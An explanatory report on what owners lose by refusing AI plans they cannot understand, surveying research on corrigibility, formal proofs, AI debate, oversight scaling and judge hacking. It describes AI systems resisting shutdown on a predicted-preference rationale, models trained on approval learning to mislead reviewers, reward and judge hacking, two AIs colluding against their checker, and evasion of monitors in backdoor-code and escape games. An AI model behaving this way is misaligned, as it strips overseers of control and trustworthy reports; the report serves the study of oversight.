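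Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed such methods, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, which cites The Information. Pachocki said he spoke up partly to keep confused reporting from starting a race towards AI that nobody can monitor. In such a race, a company that kept its models' reasoning in words would be in Anna's position, accepting any loss while its rivals took the cheaper or stronger model.

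## Checking a plan without understanding it

Reading an AI's reasoning helps Anna only as far as she can follow it, and she can't follow the port plan. The main reply to the worry about lost performance is that she only needs to know whether the plan is good, and some procedure might establish that without explaining why. If so, she could replace her rule with a looser one that allows any plan she can evaluate with AI help. She would then lose only the good plans that her checks reject or can't assess, but she would also accept any bad plans that pass them.

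### How Dai and Christiano disagreed

Wei Dai's remark that an AI limited to understandable actions can't "steal" a superhuman strategy was part of a broader objection to Christiano's goal of corrigible AI, which Dai took to mean AI that respects its user's short-term preferences. People make all kinds of mistakes when they plan, Dai wrote under Christiano's post, and an AI that respects their wishes must respect the mistakes too. Failing to understand a subtle strategy is one such mistake. An AI that knew the user's real goals and planned for them directly would do much better, and unaligned AIs could exploit the mistakes. Dai saw a basic conflict between corrigibility and competitiveness, and thought nobody should assume it away without a detailed account of how an AI could have both.

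Christiano answered that Dai had the wrong kind of preference in mind. Christiano meant an instruction more like "make me money and keep me in control of the company" than "start a car company", which a user might give after hearing that car companies are profitable. Better still would be an instruction to gather flexible influence that the user can use later. An AI with that kind of instruction can choose the port and the route by itself.

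Dai suspected Christiano of using "preferences" in a narrow sense when he argued that the AI would be safe and in a broad sense when he argued that it would be competitive. In Christiano's earlier writing, the AI learned narrow preferences, such as that its user wanted an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wanted to fix a bug without causing new ones. Christiano replied that he had never expected the narrow designs to outperform their overseer, and that they were one step in a training process that builds stronger AIs out of weaker ones. The AI that an owner finally uses would learn from an even smarter AI, which knows as much as any unaligned AI about which resources will be useful.

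He also explained that he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what a user would want after thinking the matter through. A user often can't tell whether she is in control of a situation, so her wish to be in control has to refer to what she would conclude if she understood it. Dai understood this to mean that the AI takes an action if it could produce an explanation that a hypothetical human, perhaps helped by other AIs, would judge good. On that reading, Anna's AI could carry out the port plan without her approval if it predicted that she would approve after months of study with excellent assistants, and she could avoid the 30 million loss from refusing it.

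Issa Rice pointed out that reflection is supposed to change people's minds, so an AI that serves what a user would want on reflection will often displease the current user. In Dai's example, if Christiano's AI believes that Anna would on reflection want it to keep running, it might resist when she tries to press its shutdown button. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, had used "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off.

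Christiano agreed that serving a person's reflective preferences is different from being corrigible, and said designers may want to enforce corrigibility anyway, for robustness. He also expected that if a well-calibrated AI understood this discussion and decided not to be corrigible, it would be right on average. Dai objected that the AI would have to learn how to reflect on somebody's behalf, and to start from the right person and her actual state of mind. Christiano accepted that the AI must be trying to do the right thing, and said the approach would fail mainly if it were not.

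Their last disagreement was about resources that a user doesn't know are valuable, such as a reputation or a technology that takes many years to develop. Christiano thought that if the user expects her rivals' resources to be more useful than hers, her AI does better by her own judgment by copying them. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program, where he could know that his opponent was getting the better position but have no way to respond except to hand every move to an AI of his own that plays to win. Christiano wrote that he might be skipping too many steps to make sense and probably wouldn't have time to continue.

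Dai's criticism holds for an AI that follows its user's present judgement. Christiano didn't really dispute that, since his AI follows a judgement the user hasn't made yet. He had shown how the loss could vanish if the AI predicts that judgement well, but not how anybody would know that it does. Anna would have to trust her AI's prediction of her opinion, and she can't test it by asking herself, because she hasn't done the months of study.

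### When checking is easier than finding

She could still try to check the plan itself. Multiplying 83 by 97 on paper takes a minute and gives 8,051. Finding those two factors from 8,051 takes much longer. Many problems are likewise easier to check than to solve, which is why people hope that a weak overseer can check a strong AI.

Whether Anna can check a plan without understanding it depends on what the AI claims. If it proposes a 900-kilometre route, she can check the length by adding up the legs, but that won't help her check a claim that no route is shorter. She rarely needs to know whether a plan is the best possible, though, because a plan worth 90 million is worth having even if another is worth 95 million.

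In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike offers the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He gives the example of finding bugs. People are bad at it, but if a language model points to a particular input and the line where the code goes wrong, a programmer can judge fairly easily whether the bug is real. However, she can't tell from the reports how many bugs the AI missed, which an owner also needs to know. Similarly, Anna could quickly confirm a warning about the hulls, but getting no warnings would prove little.

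### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the best evidence that a check can replace understanding. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians could follow it, and they accepted it for eleven years before somebody found the mistake. The proof that succeeded, in 1976, relies on a computer to check more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to understand the whole proof. A rule that people must understand a proof would have excluded this one, although it would have admitted Kempe's.

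In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the theorem and the proof as code, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, whether the author was honest or whether anyone can follow it. That suits language models, which are increasingly good at mathematics but still make mistakes. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose having the models write formal proofs to remedy their unreliability, and test the method on open problems.

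OpenAI's releases in 2026 show the difference that machine-checked proofs make. In February the company published its attempts at ten research-level problems and admitted, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August it released ten new results, each with a Lean proof, in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI explains that the model generated the arguments and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. The Lean proofs make that promise more reasonable, because they offer a way to check the arguments other than reading all 249 pages.

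On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, but OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean versions could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version. If each family has one main result, roughly 215 main results had no formal version.

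The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects people to find more errors. Lean catches this kind of mistake because the next step no longer follows, but a human referee can easily miss it, especially with several hundred papers to review.

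Formal checking also seems to take much less time than finding the proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that translating the argument into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

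Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. If someone defines a term slightly wrongly, or adds an assumption that makes the theorem much easier to prove, Lean will accept a valid proof of something else. So a mathematician still has to read the statement and its definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof but still requires understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, has said only that somebody has "apparently" solved it and that the proof needs examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

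Mathematicians also want more from a proof than confirmation that the theorem is true. Mint reports doubts about whether the AI's solutions are clear enough for others to build on. An independent advisory group that helped OpenAI with the release called it a first step towards human understanding of the results, and stressed that the group's involvement didn't validate them. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true loses nothing by not understanding the proof, but for someone who wants ideas for her next theorem, some of the proof's value comes from understanding it, which a Lean certificate doesn't provide.

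### Plans that nobody can specify

Anna's difficulty starts earlier, because there is no formal statement of what a good shipping plan is. Suppose she hires a contractor to write booking software and wants to verify the code. Tools can prove that a program meets its specification, but writing a full specification may take as much work as writing the software. She would also have to know what she wants in that much detail, and she usually doesn't. A specification for the port plan would have to cover the hulls, the crews and whatever else she hasn't thought of, as well as the behaviour of rivals, customers and weather for ten years.

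Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI plan for a "pivotal act" exists that people could check first and then use safely. He uses the term for a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his view, an AI that can find such a step must know things that people don't. Its plan would work through a huge domain that people only partly understand, so nobody could foresee all the consequences from reading it. If people can foresee every effect of an AI's actions, he writes, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain.

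He gives the example of an air conditioner shown to somebody in the thirteenth century. She could study a correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics she has never heard of.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't fit experience of research and development, where verification is much easier than generation in almost every field. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act. AI could reduce the danger in smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risk convincingly, and people might check those contributions one at a time. He acknowledges in the section heading that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, and adds that his main hopes for alignment don't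 depend on this one.

Examples that support him are easy to find. A buyer can measure how fast a computer chip runs without being able to design one, and physicists can test a theory they would never have invented. But in these cases people learn whether the thing works by trying it. The woman from the thirteenth century could also evaluate the air conditioner by switching it on. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where the first trial is also the first real use and nobody can undo a failure. It is weaker for most of what companies do.

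It also matters whether the proposer wants to fool the checker. A chip designer who only wants to impress buyers will usually make a fast chip, because that is the easiest way to impress them. But a speed test won't catch a designer who deliberately hides a fault in the chip. Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that might deceive people, while Christiano's evidence comes mostly from fields where few people try to deceive others.

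John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks most of his disagreement with Christiano comes from differing views on whether solutions are generally easy to verify. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks they are, and finds that if he assumes this himself, his views mostly match Christiano's. People tend to answer this question from experience in their own fields.

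Anna can at least try the port plan with two ships for two months. She can then check the AI's forecasts of port fees and waiting times against the accounts, without knowing how it made them. The trial won't show her how rivals would respond to half a fleet, or what would happen to the hulls in year eleven.

### Two AIs arguing before a weaker judge

If the overseer can't find the flaws herself, another AI could look for them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AIs debate in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. The judge needn't understand the whole question, only the point on which the debaters finally disagree. In Anna's case, one AI would argue for the minor port and the other against it, and the second would have a strong incentive to bring up the hulls.

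Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Some judges held mainstream beliefs and others were sceptics. They heard either two AIs arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser, a setup called consultancy. They judged about 70% of claims correctly after a debate, roughly 10 percentage points better than with a single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics.

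Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got larger gains in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read, while the debaters had the text and could quote from it. Human judges were correct 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges went from 48%, no better than guessing, to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for instance by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing one. This suggests that the truth is easier to argue for, at least when both sides can quote the evidence.

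The judge there lacked information, whereas Anna has all the forecasts but can't put them together. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), covers both situations, with weak models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information, which is the situation most like the port plan.

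In a long plan, a dishonest debater can also divide a false argument into so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. If one of a thousand forecasts is wrong, and Anna has time to check ten of them at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose a new form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and prove that an honest debater can win it with about as much computing as its opponent uses. The proof needs a stability assumption, roughly that the verdict doesn't depend on tiny errors in judging the individual steps. A plan that barely beats the alternative might not satisfy it.

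An owner might also train the planner and the checker as two parts of one network, so that the checker has access to whatever the planner has learned. But the network could still contain information about a plan's consequences that the checker doesn't use when it answers a question.

Debate also assumes that the debaters are opponents. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that secretly wants staples designing a machine, and a second AI that secretly wants paperclips checking the design. If the checker can verify the designer's commitments, the two can agree that the checker will approve the design in return for a share of the gains. This would require far more capable systems than the ones in these experiments, but an owner using two copies of the same model shouldn't assume that they will work against each other.

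### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An overseer who approves a plan because of its explanation may be responding only to how good the explanation sounds. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations when it explained them, whether or not the recommendations were correct. They were no more accurate with the explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was.

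In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary training on human approval made a model better at convincing people but no better at its tasks, though nobody had trained it to persuade. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to check the model's answers to questions about a long text, or to check its computer programs. After the training, the rate at which they approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

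Suppose an AI proposes 100 good plans and 100 bad ones, and Anna approves 80 of the good and 20 of the bad, so 80% of the plans she approves are good. Training on her approvals then teaches the AI to explain itself better, and she now approves 90 of the good plans and 45 of the bad. Her approval rate has risen from 50% to about 68%, and she probably feels that communication has improved, but the share of approved plans that are good has fallen from 80% to two-thirds.

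This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever gets approved, and a convincing explanation gets bad plans approved as well as good ones. Anna's rule has this weakness because she approves a plan if she could explain to somebody else why it should work. A plan with a neat but false rationale passes that test more easily than one that works for many small reasons. Prover-verifier games are meant to counter this by showing the checker misleading solutions during training, but they require problems with known answers. If Anna judges the plan only by the trial with two ships, the AI gains nothing from a more convincing explanation.

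### Understanding the goal and the limits

Anna could also insist on understanding what the AI is trying to achieve and what it must not do, and leave the tactics to the AI. Christiano seems to have had something like this in mind when he told Dai that the AI should pursue the kind of resources its user thinks are valuable, without downsides she would consider serious. Owners already treat human managers this way, and few could explain every decision a good manager makes.

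Anna might ask for the highest profit over ten years on three conditions: the company borrows no more than 20 million, every ship keeps to its maintenance schedule, and the fleet can return to the old route within 60 days. Suppose keeping up the repairs lowers the port plan's profit by 10 million, while skipping them costs 20 million in year eleven. Without the conditions, the AI reports a profit of 90 million, but Anna ends up with 70 million after the year-eleven cost. With them, she gets 80 million without having to understand the forecasts, which is 20 million more than she would get from the best plan she can understand.

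This works because she thought to set a condition on the hulls. The AI will look hardest for profit in whatever her conditions leave out, since that is where it has the most freedom. It might wear out the crews, or drop a customer of thirty years whose loyalty doesn't show up in the forecasts. Dai's worry about resources that a user doesn't recognise as valuable applies here, because an AI can sacrifice the company's reputation for profit without breaking any rule about debt or maintenance.

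A condition that the owner stays in control is even harder to enforce. As Christiano said, she may not be able to tell whether she is in control. He also lists persuasion among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, someone who wants to misuse it can try to change what she wants.

The 60-day condition protects her better than a longer list would, because it lets her back out of harms she never thought to mention. But she has to notice them first, and a damaged hull can look fine for years.

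## Whether the cost grows as AI becomes more capable

Anna can set her conditions for today's AI, but next year's version will search more widely, and Ben will have it too. If the plans she can understand improve as fast as the ones she can't, her rule will keep costing her about what it costs now. If they don't, in a few years she may lose far more than the 30 million she now loses by refusing the port plan. Researchers don't seem to have measured the comprehension cost across several generations of AI, so we have to rely on simple models and evidence about related questions.

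### A model of a stronger search

This report illustrates the question with its own model, which is not a published result. An AI draws N plans at random, learns the value of each and keeps the best. A more capable AI draws more plans. People understand some of the plans, and whether they understand a plan is unrelated to its value. The comprehension cost is the expected value of the best plan overall minus that of the best plan people understand.

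If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of N plans is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the average for N = 100, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for 1,000,000. Each hundredfold increase in N adds less than the one before. The chance that a plan lies more than x standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the best plan lies near the point where that chance is 1 in N, which is about √(2 ln N). This formula slightly overestimates the best value, but it shows why the growth is slow.

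If people understand 1% of all plans, Anna's performance loss shrinks as the AI searches more plans. When the AI draws 10,000 plans, she chooses from 100 and loses 3.85 − 2.51 = 1.34. When it draws a million, she chooses from 10,000 and loses 4.86 − 3.85 = 1.01. If people understand only 100 plans however many the AI draws, her score stays at 2.51 and her loss grows from 1.34 to about 2.36.

Very good plans are more common under an exponential distribution, where the chance that a plan is worth more than x units is e^(−x). Among plans that exceed any given value, the excess has the same distribution as the original values. So the worst of N plans is worth 1/N on average, the next is worth 1/(N−1) more, and so on up to the best, which is worth 1 more than the second best. The expected value of the best plan is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, or roughly ln N + 0.58. With a 1% share, Anna gives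 up ln N − ln(N/100) = ln 100, or about 4.6 units, at every N.

In some fields the best plans are worth many times as much as a typical one. A Pareto distribution with index 2 describes this, with a chance of 1/x² that a plan is worth more than x. The best of N plans is then worth about 1.77√N on average. Anna, choosing from 1% of the plans, gets about a tenth of what Ben gets at every N, but the absolute gap between them grows tenfold each time N grows a hundredfold.

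| Distribution of plan values | Plans people understand | Cost at N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1% | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| Normal | 100 | 1.34 | 2.36 |
| Exponential | 1% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Exponential | 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 1% | 160 | 1,600 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 100 | 160 | 1,750 |

The units differ between distributions, so only changes along a row are meaningful. Ways of loading a ship probably differ by a few percent, with thin tails. Ideas for new businesses are probably closer to the Pareto case, because a few successes make far more money than the rest.

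Whether people can understand a fixed share of the AI's plans or only a fixed number depends partly on how the owner chooses a plan. If Anna reads whatever the AI proposes, she has time for perhaps 100 plans a year, and she gives up more performance as the AI becomes more capable. If she asks the AI to search for the best plan she would understand, it can look through millions. But there may be a limited number of simple plans for running a freight company, and once the AI has found them all, further search turns up only complicated ones.

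The model doesn't include any link between how strange a plan is and how good it is. Suppose the best plans are the strangest, so people understand every plan up to 2 standard deviations above average quality and none beyond that. The cost then rises from 1.85 to 2.86 standard deviations as N goes from 10,000 to a million, regardless of the share of plans people understand.

The model also assumes that the AI knows every plan's true value. If it instead scores the understandable plans correctly and the others with a bell-curve error of standard deviation s, Ben's highest-scoring plan will tend to be overrated. When N is 10,000, his plan is worth 3.85/√(1 + s²) on average, while Anna's is worth 2.51, so her rule makes her better off if s is more than about 1.17. When N is a million and she understands 1% of the plans, an s of 0.77 is enough. A stronger search can therefore make a comprehension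 requirement more valuable, because it tends to select plans with more inflated scores. But if she understands only 100 of the million plans, the threshold rises to about 1.66.

The plans here are also random draws, whereas a real AI builds new plans from good old ones and starts from a higher average each year. This helps Anna as well as Ben if both kinds of plan improve, which isn't guaranteed.

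### Understanding late

People may come to understand a plan some time after the AI finds it, as the physicists did with the ring in the gravitational-wave detector. If this always takes L months, Anna can do today whatever Ben could do L months ago.

One way to measure this loss in performance is by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that Ben's AI can do tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as those Anna can use hers for. With a doubling time of four months, a 12-month lag gives a factor of 8, so when Ben's AI can do a 40-hour job, Anna can use hers only for jobs of up to 5 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor is about 3.3 and her limit is roughly 12 hours.

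A job eight times as long isn't worth eight times as much, so these factors are a poor guide to profit. But they do show that a constant lag keeps the ratio constant. If Ben's fortune triples every year and Anna's follows the same path a year later, she always has a third of what he has. If hers grew at a slower rate instead, she would eventually have almost nothing by comparison.

Assuming a constant lag is optimistic, though. If the lag grows from 12 to 24 months while the doubling time stays at four months, the factor rises from 8 to 64. Professional Go players' gains from strong engines levelled off within two years. If players learn the engines' easiest ideas first, the remaining ones may take much longer, or players may never understand them.

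### Human and engine chess teams

Chess has a long record of people making decisions with machines that became stronger than they were. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Both could consult a computer, and the match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) writes that he hoped to combine the best of man and machine and reach the highest level of chess ever played. Each player had the final say over his moves, which Anna also wants, but nobody required him to understand the moves he chose.

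From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments on the internet allowed any mixture of people and engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, won the first one using three computers, beating teams that included strong grandmasters. The Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Another engine playing alone got further but lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine.

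The amateurs presumably understood less about chess than the grandmasters they beat, so they must have contributed largely through how they used the computers. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of evaluating plans well than for the value of understanding them.

Chess engines playing alone were already catching up with human-engine teams. In 2007, a 32-processor machine without human help finished first in the qualifying stage of the sixth Freestyle tournament, ahead of more than a hundred other entrants (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). The teams still had better results over the whole series from 2005 to 2008.

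*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis, compared the teams' moves with those of engines from the same years, using a newer engine, Stockfish 4, as the judge. The two groups were about the same size, but the teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices. They did slightly worse than the engines when judged by the size of their mistakes. So whether the teams had an advantage in move quality depends on the measure, even in the years when they were winning tournaments.

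By 2014, human-engine teams had a small lead over engines playing alone. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, the chess organiser Nickel (2014) reports results from a tournament with 30 entrants after 18 of its 29 rounds. The teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines, scoring 55.7% of the points, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 40. The teams played White more often, which is an advantage. Averaging their scores with each colour gives 54.4%, a lead of about 31 points, and with so few games the result could easily be luck. The strongest private engine, on powerful hardware, scored evenly against the teams over 30 games.

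Most of the human contributions Nickel lists involved managing the engines. The humans decided how long to think, prepared openings, compared engines that disagreed, and chose between moves that the engines rated equally. They also made mistakes. In one game, a player trusted several engines that rated his position as equal and missed a winning attack that his opponent had noticed on his own screen. *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that a human-engine team still won the event.

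In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine finished first and the best human team came third. One tournament isn't enough to date the change exactly, but humans probably stopped adding measurable strength at this speed of play between 2014 and 2017. That is 17 to 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so people could still improve machines' decisions long after machines had overtaken them.

They lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any engine. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives examples from the years when research still helped. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a new move that engines had missed because it seems at first to lose a piece. After engines based on neural networks arrived, Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came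 from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end without a win.

The economist Tyler Cowen once presented teams of humans and chess engines as a model for the future of work. In *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he writes that engines have for years been too strong for such teams to make sense. Choosing between engines has become useful again, but a program now does the choosing. One such program combines up to ten differently trained systems, starting with AlphaZero, and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

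The chess record suggests that an owner's final say over an AI's plans improves performance at first, then makes no difference, and then lowers it as the AI improves. The writer Gwern, whom avturchin (2018) quotes in *Gwern about centaurs*, says teams of humans and machines were useful for barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go, and calls it irresponsible to have offered them as reassurance about jobs. A commenter objected that games with complete information and a limited set of moves are a poor guide to other work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalized from chess when they liked the lesson. Anna knows things about her crews and customers that the AI doesn't, an advantage no chess player has over an engine. She will probably keep adding something for longer than chess players did, but she loses that advantage if she gives the AI the same information.

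### How oversight scales

An owner who can't follow an AI's plan may still have a weaker AI check it, if the checker can keep up as the planning AI becomes more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* measures this in four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an AI that tries to get past it, called the Houdini. Engels and colleagues paired many language models against each other in both roles and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

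"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. The paper predicts that skill at each game stays flat until a model is able to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and stops rising when no better play exists. If the Houdini's line is steeper than the Guard's, oversight gets harder even when both improve in general ability at the same rate.

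| Game | Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the secret enemy among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the true side after two AIs argue | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

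With a gap of 400 Elo points, the stronger player in chess scores about 91% of the available points. In Debate, a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so a 51.7% success rate is almost no oversight. In all four games, success tends to fall as the gap widens, towards 50% in Debate and towards zero in the others.

These figures already assume that the owner uses the best number of intermediate overseers. She can have a weak model watch a slightly stronger one, which then watches the next, instead of having the weak model watch a much stronger one directly. Every step has to succeed. Suppose both lines have a slope of 1, and the game favours the Guard by 400 points when the two models are equally able. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, a single Guard wins half the time. With one model in between, each step covers 200 points and the Guard wins 76% of the time, so both steps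 succeed about 58% of the time. With three models in between, the rate falls to 52% because there are four steps that could fail. When the game favours the Houdini at equal ability, extra steps usually don't help.

The steps also repeat with each new generation of AI. If oversight has a 90% chance of working in each generation and any failure is permanent, the chance that it works for ten generations in a row is 35%.

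There are reasons not to take the success rates too literally. Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive rather than training them to be, and the hidden faults were often obvious to humans. Smarter Houdinis weren't better at hiding faults, only at writing a faulty program that otherwise worked, so the steep slope in Backdoor Code may partly reflect programming skill. The wargame is a role-play that a third model narrates. The Guards played against a hostile AI, while Anna's is obedient and merely strange to her. Her checker has an easier job, so the performance she gives up should grow more slowly than these rates suggest.

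### Judges that fall behind

Several studies from 2026 train an AI on another model's verdicts and examine how that judge performs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of a set of competition-style maths problems by itself. The trained model, from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. As training continued, the judge approved more and more of the trained model's answers while fewer of them were right. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge.

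Kenton and colleagues then had the model play a critic that argued against each solution, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The share of correct answers on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. When they weakened the judge further, adding a round in which the solver could answer the critic made up for the weaker judge. So when an overseer falls behind the AI, more debate can recover some of the lost performance.

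This worked only when the critic was limited to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every case because length impressed the judge. But the limit also stops the critic from properly explaining complicated flaws, and a flaw in a ten-year shipping plan could easily take more than 150 words to explain.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the gap between the model being trained and its judge matters, or only the judge's own skill. Wang trained two small models on grade-school maths against judges that were mostly larger. The judges were frozen, so they could not learn from being fooled, and even those several times the model's size approved more wrong answers as training went on. One judge with nearly five times as many weights as the model accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

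In a comparison Wang planned in advance, one judge was 6.3 times as large as the model it judged and the other was 4.9 times as large. The first judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner, although it should have lasted at least as long as the second if relative size determined how quickly a judge is fooled. The first judge was smaller in absolute terms, and across the 12 pairings, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled.

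If this holds more widely, a stronger AI doesn't automatically make a given overseer worse, and the owner gains most from a more skilled overseer. But only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the model did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an overseer much less capable than the AI, which is Anna's situation. With 12 pairings, Wang also couldn't formally separate the two explanations.

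*FormalJudge* (2026) provides evidence that a growing gap does matter. It tested how well judges detected deception in records of what agents had done, using models with 7 to 72 billion weights in all 16 combinations of judge and agent. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and smaller judges did worse. Asking a judge to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Accuracy held up when the language model only extracted individual facts and a program checked the logic by fixed rules. With this method, a 7-billion-weight judge did better on the largest agents than the best ordinary judge. The method depends on somebody stating the rules precisely, which was also the difficulty with proving that a shipping plan is good.

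People may also fall behind because relying on a good AI weakens the skill needed to check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* collects studies in which users treat a fluent style or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such shortcuts save time and usually work, and they cause problems less often as the AI gets better.

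### What could slow the growth or stop it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automating AI research can widen this gap by increasing the need for oversight, or narrow it by adding to people's capacity to understand and control the work. Extra capacity doesn't always lead to more oversight, because a company may decide that using it would take too much time or money.

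Better AI could add to that capacity by teaching. Four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying a few examples, and a future AI could presumably teach its own ideas, adapt to the pupil and answer questions. If such teaching cut Anna's lag from 12 months to 6, with a doubling time of four months, Ben's lead would shrink from a factor of 8 to about 2.8. Skill at teaching also makes an AI better at convincing her of plans that don't work, so the gain is real only if she tests what she has learned, for instance by predicting a plan's results before they come in.

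Tools that read a model's internal workings could help where its explanations can't, because they don't rely on the model's own account. So far these tools lag behind the models, and OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are still tiny. Such transformers use more computing in exchange for being easier to understand, as does a smaller model that reasons for longer. This trade looks better as computing gets cheaper, unless competitors spend the savings on stronger models.

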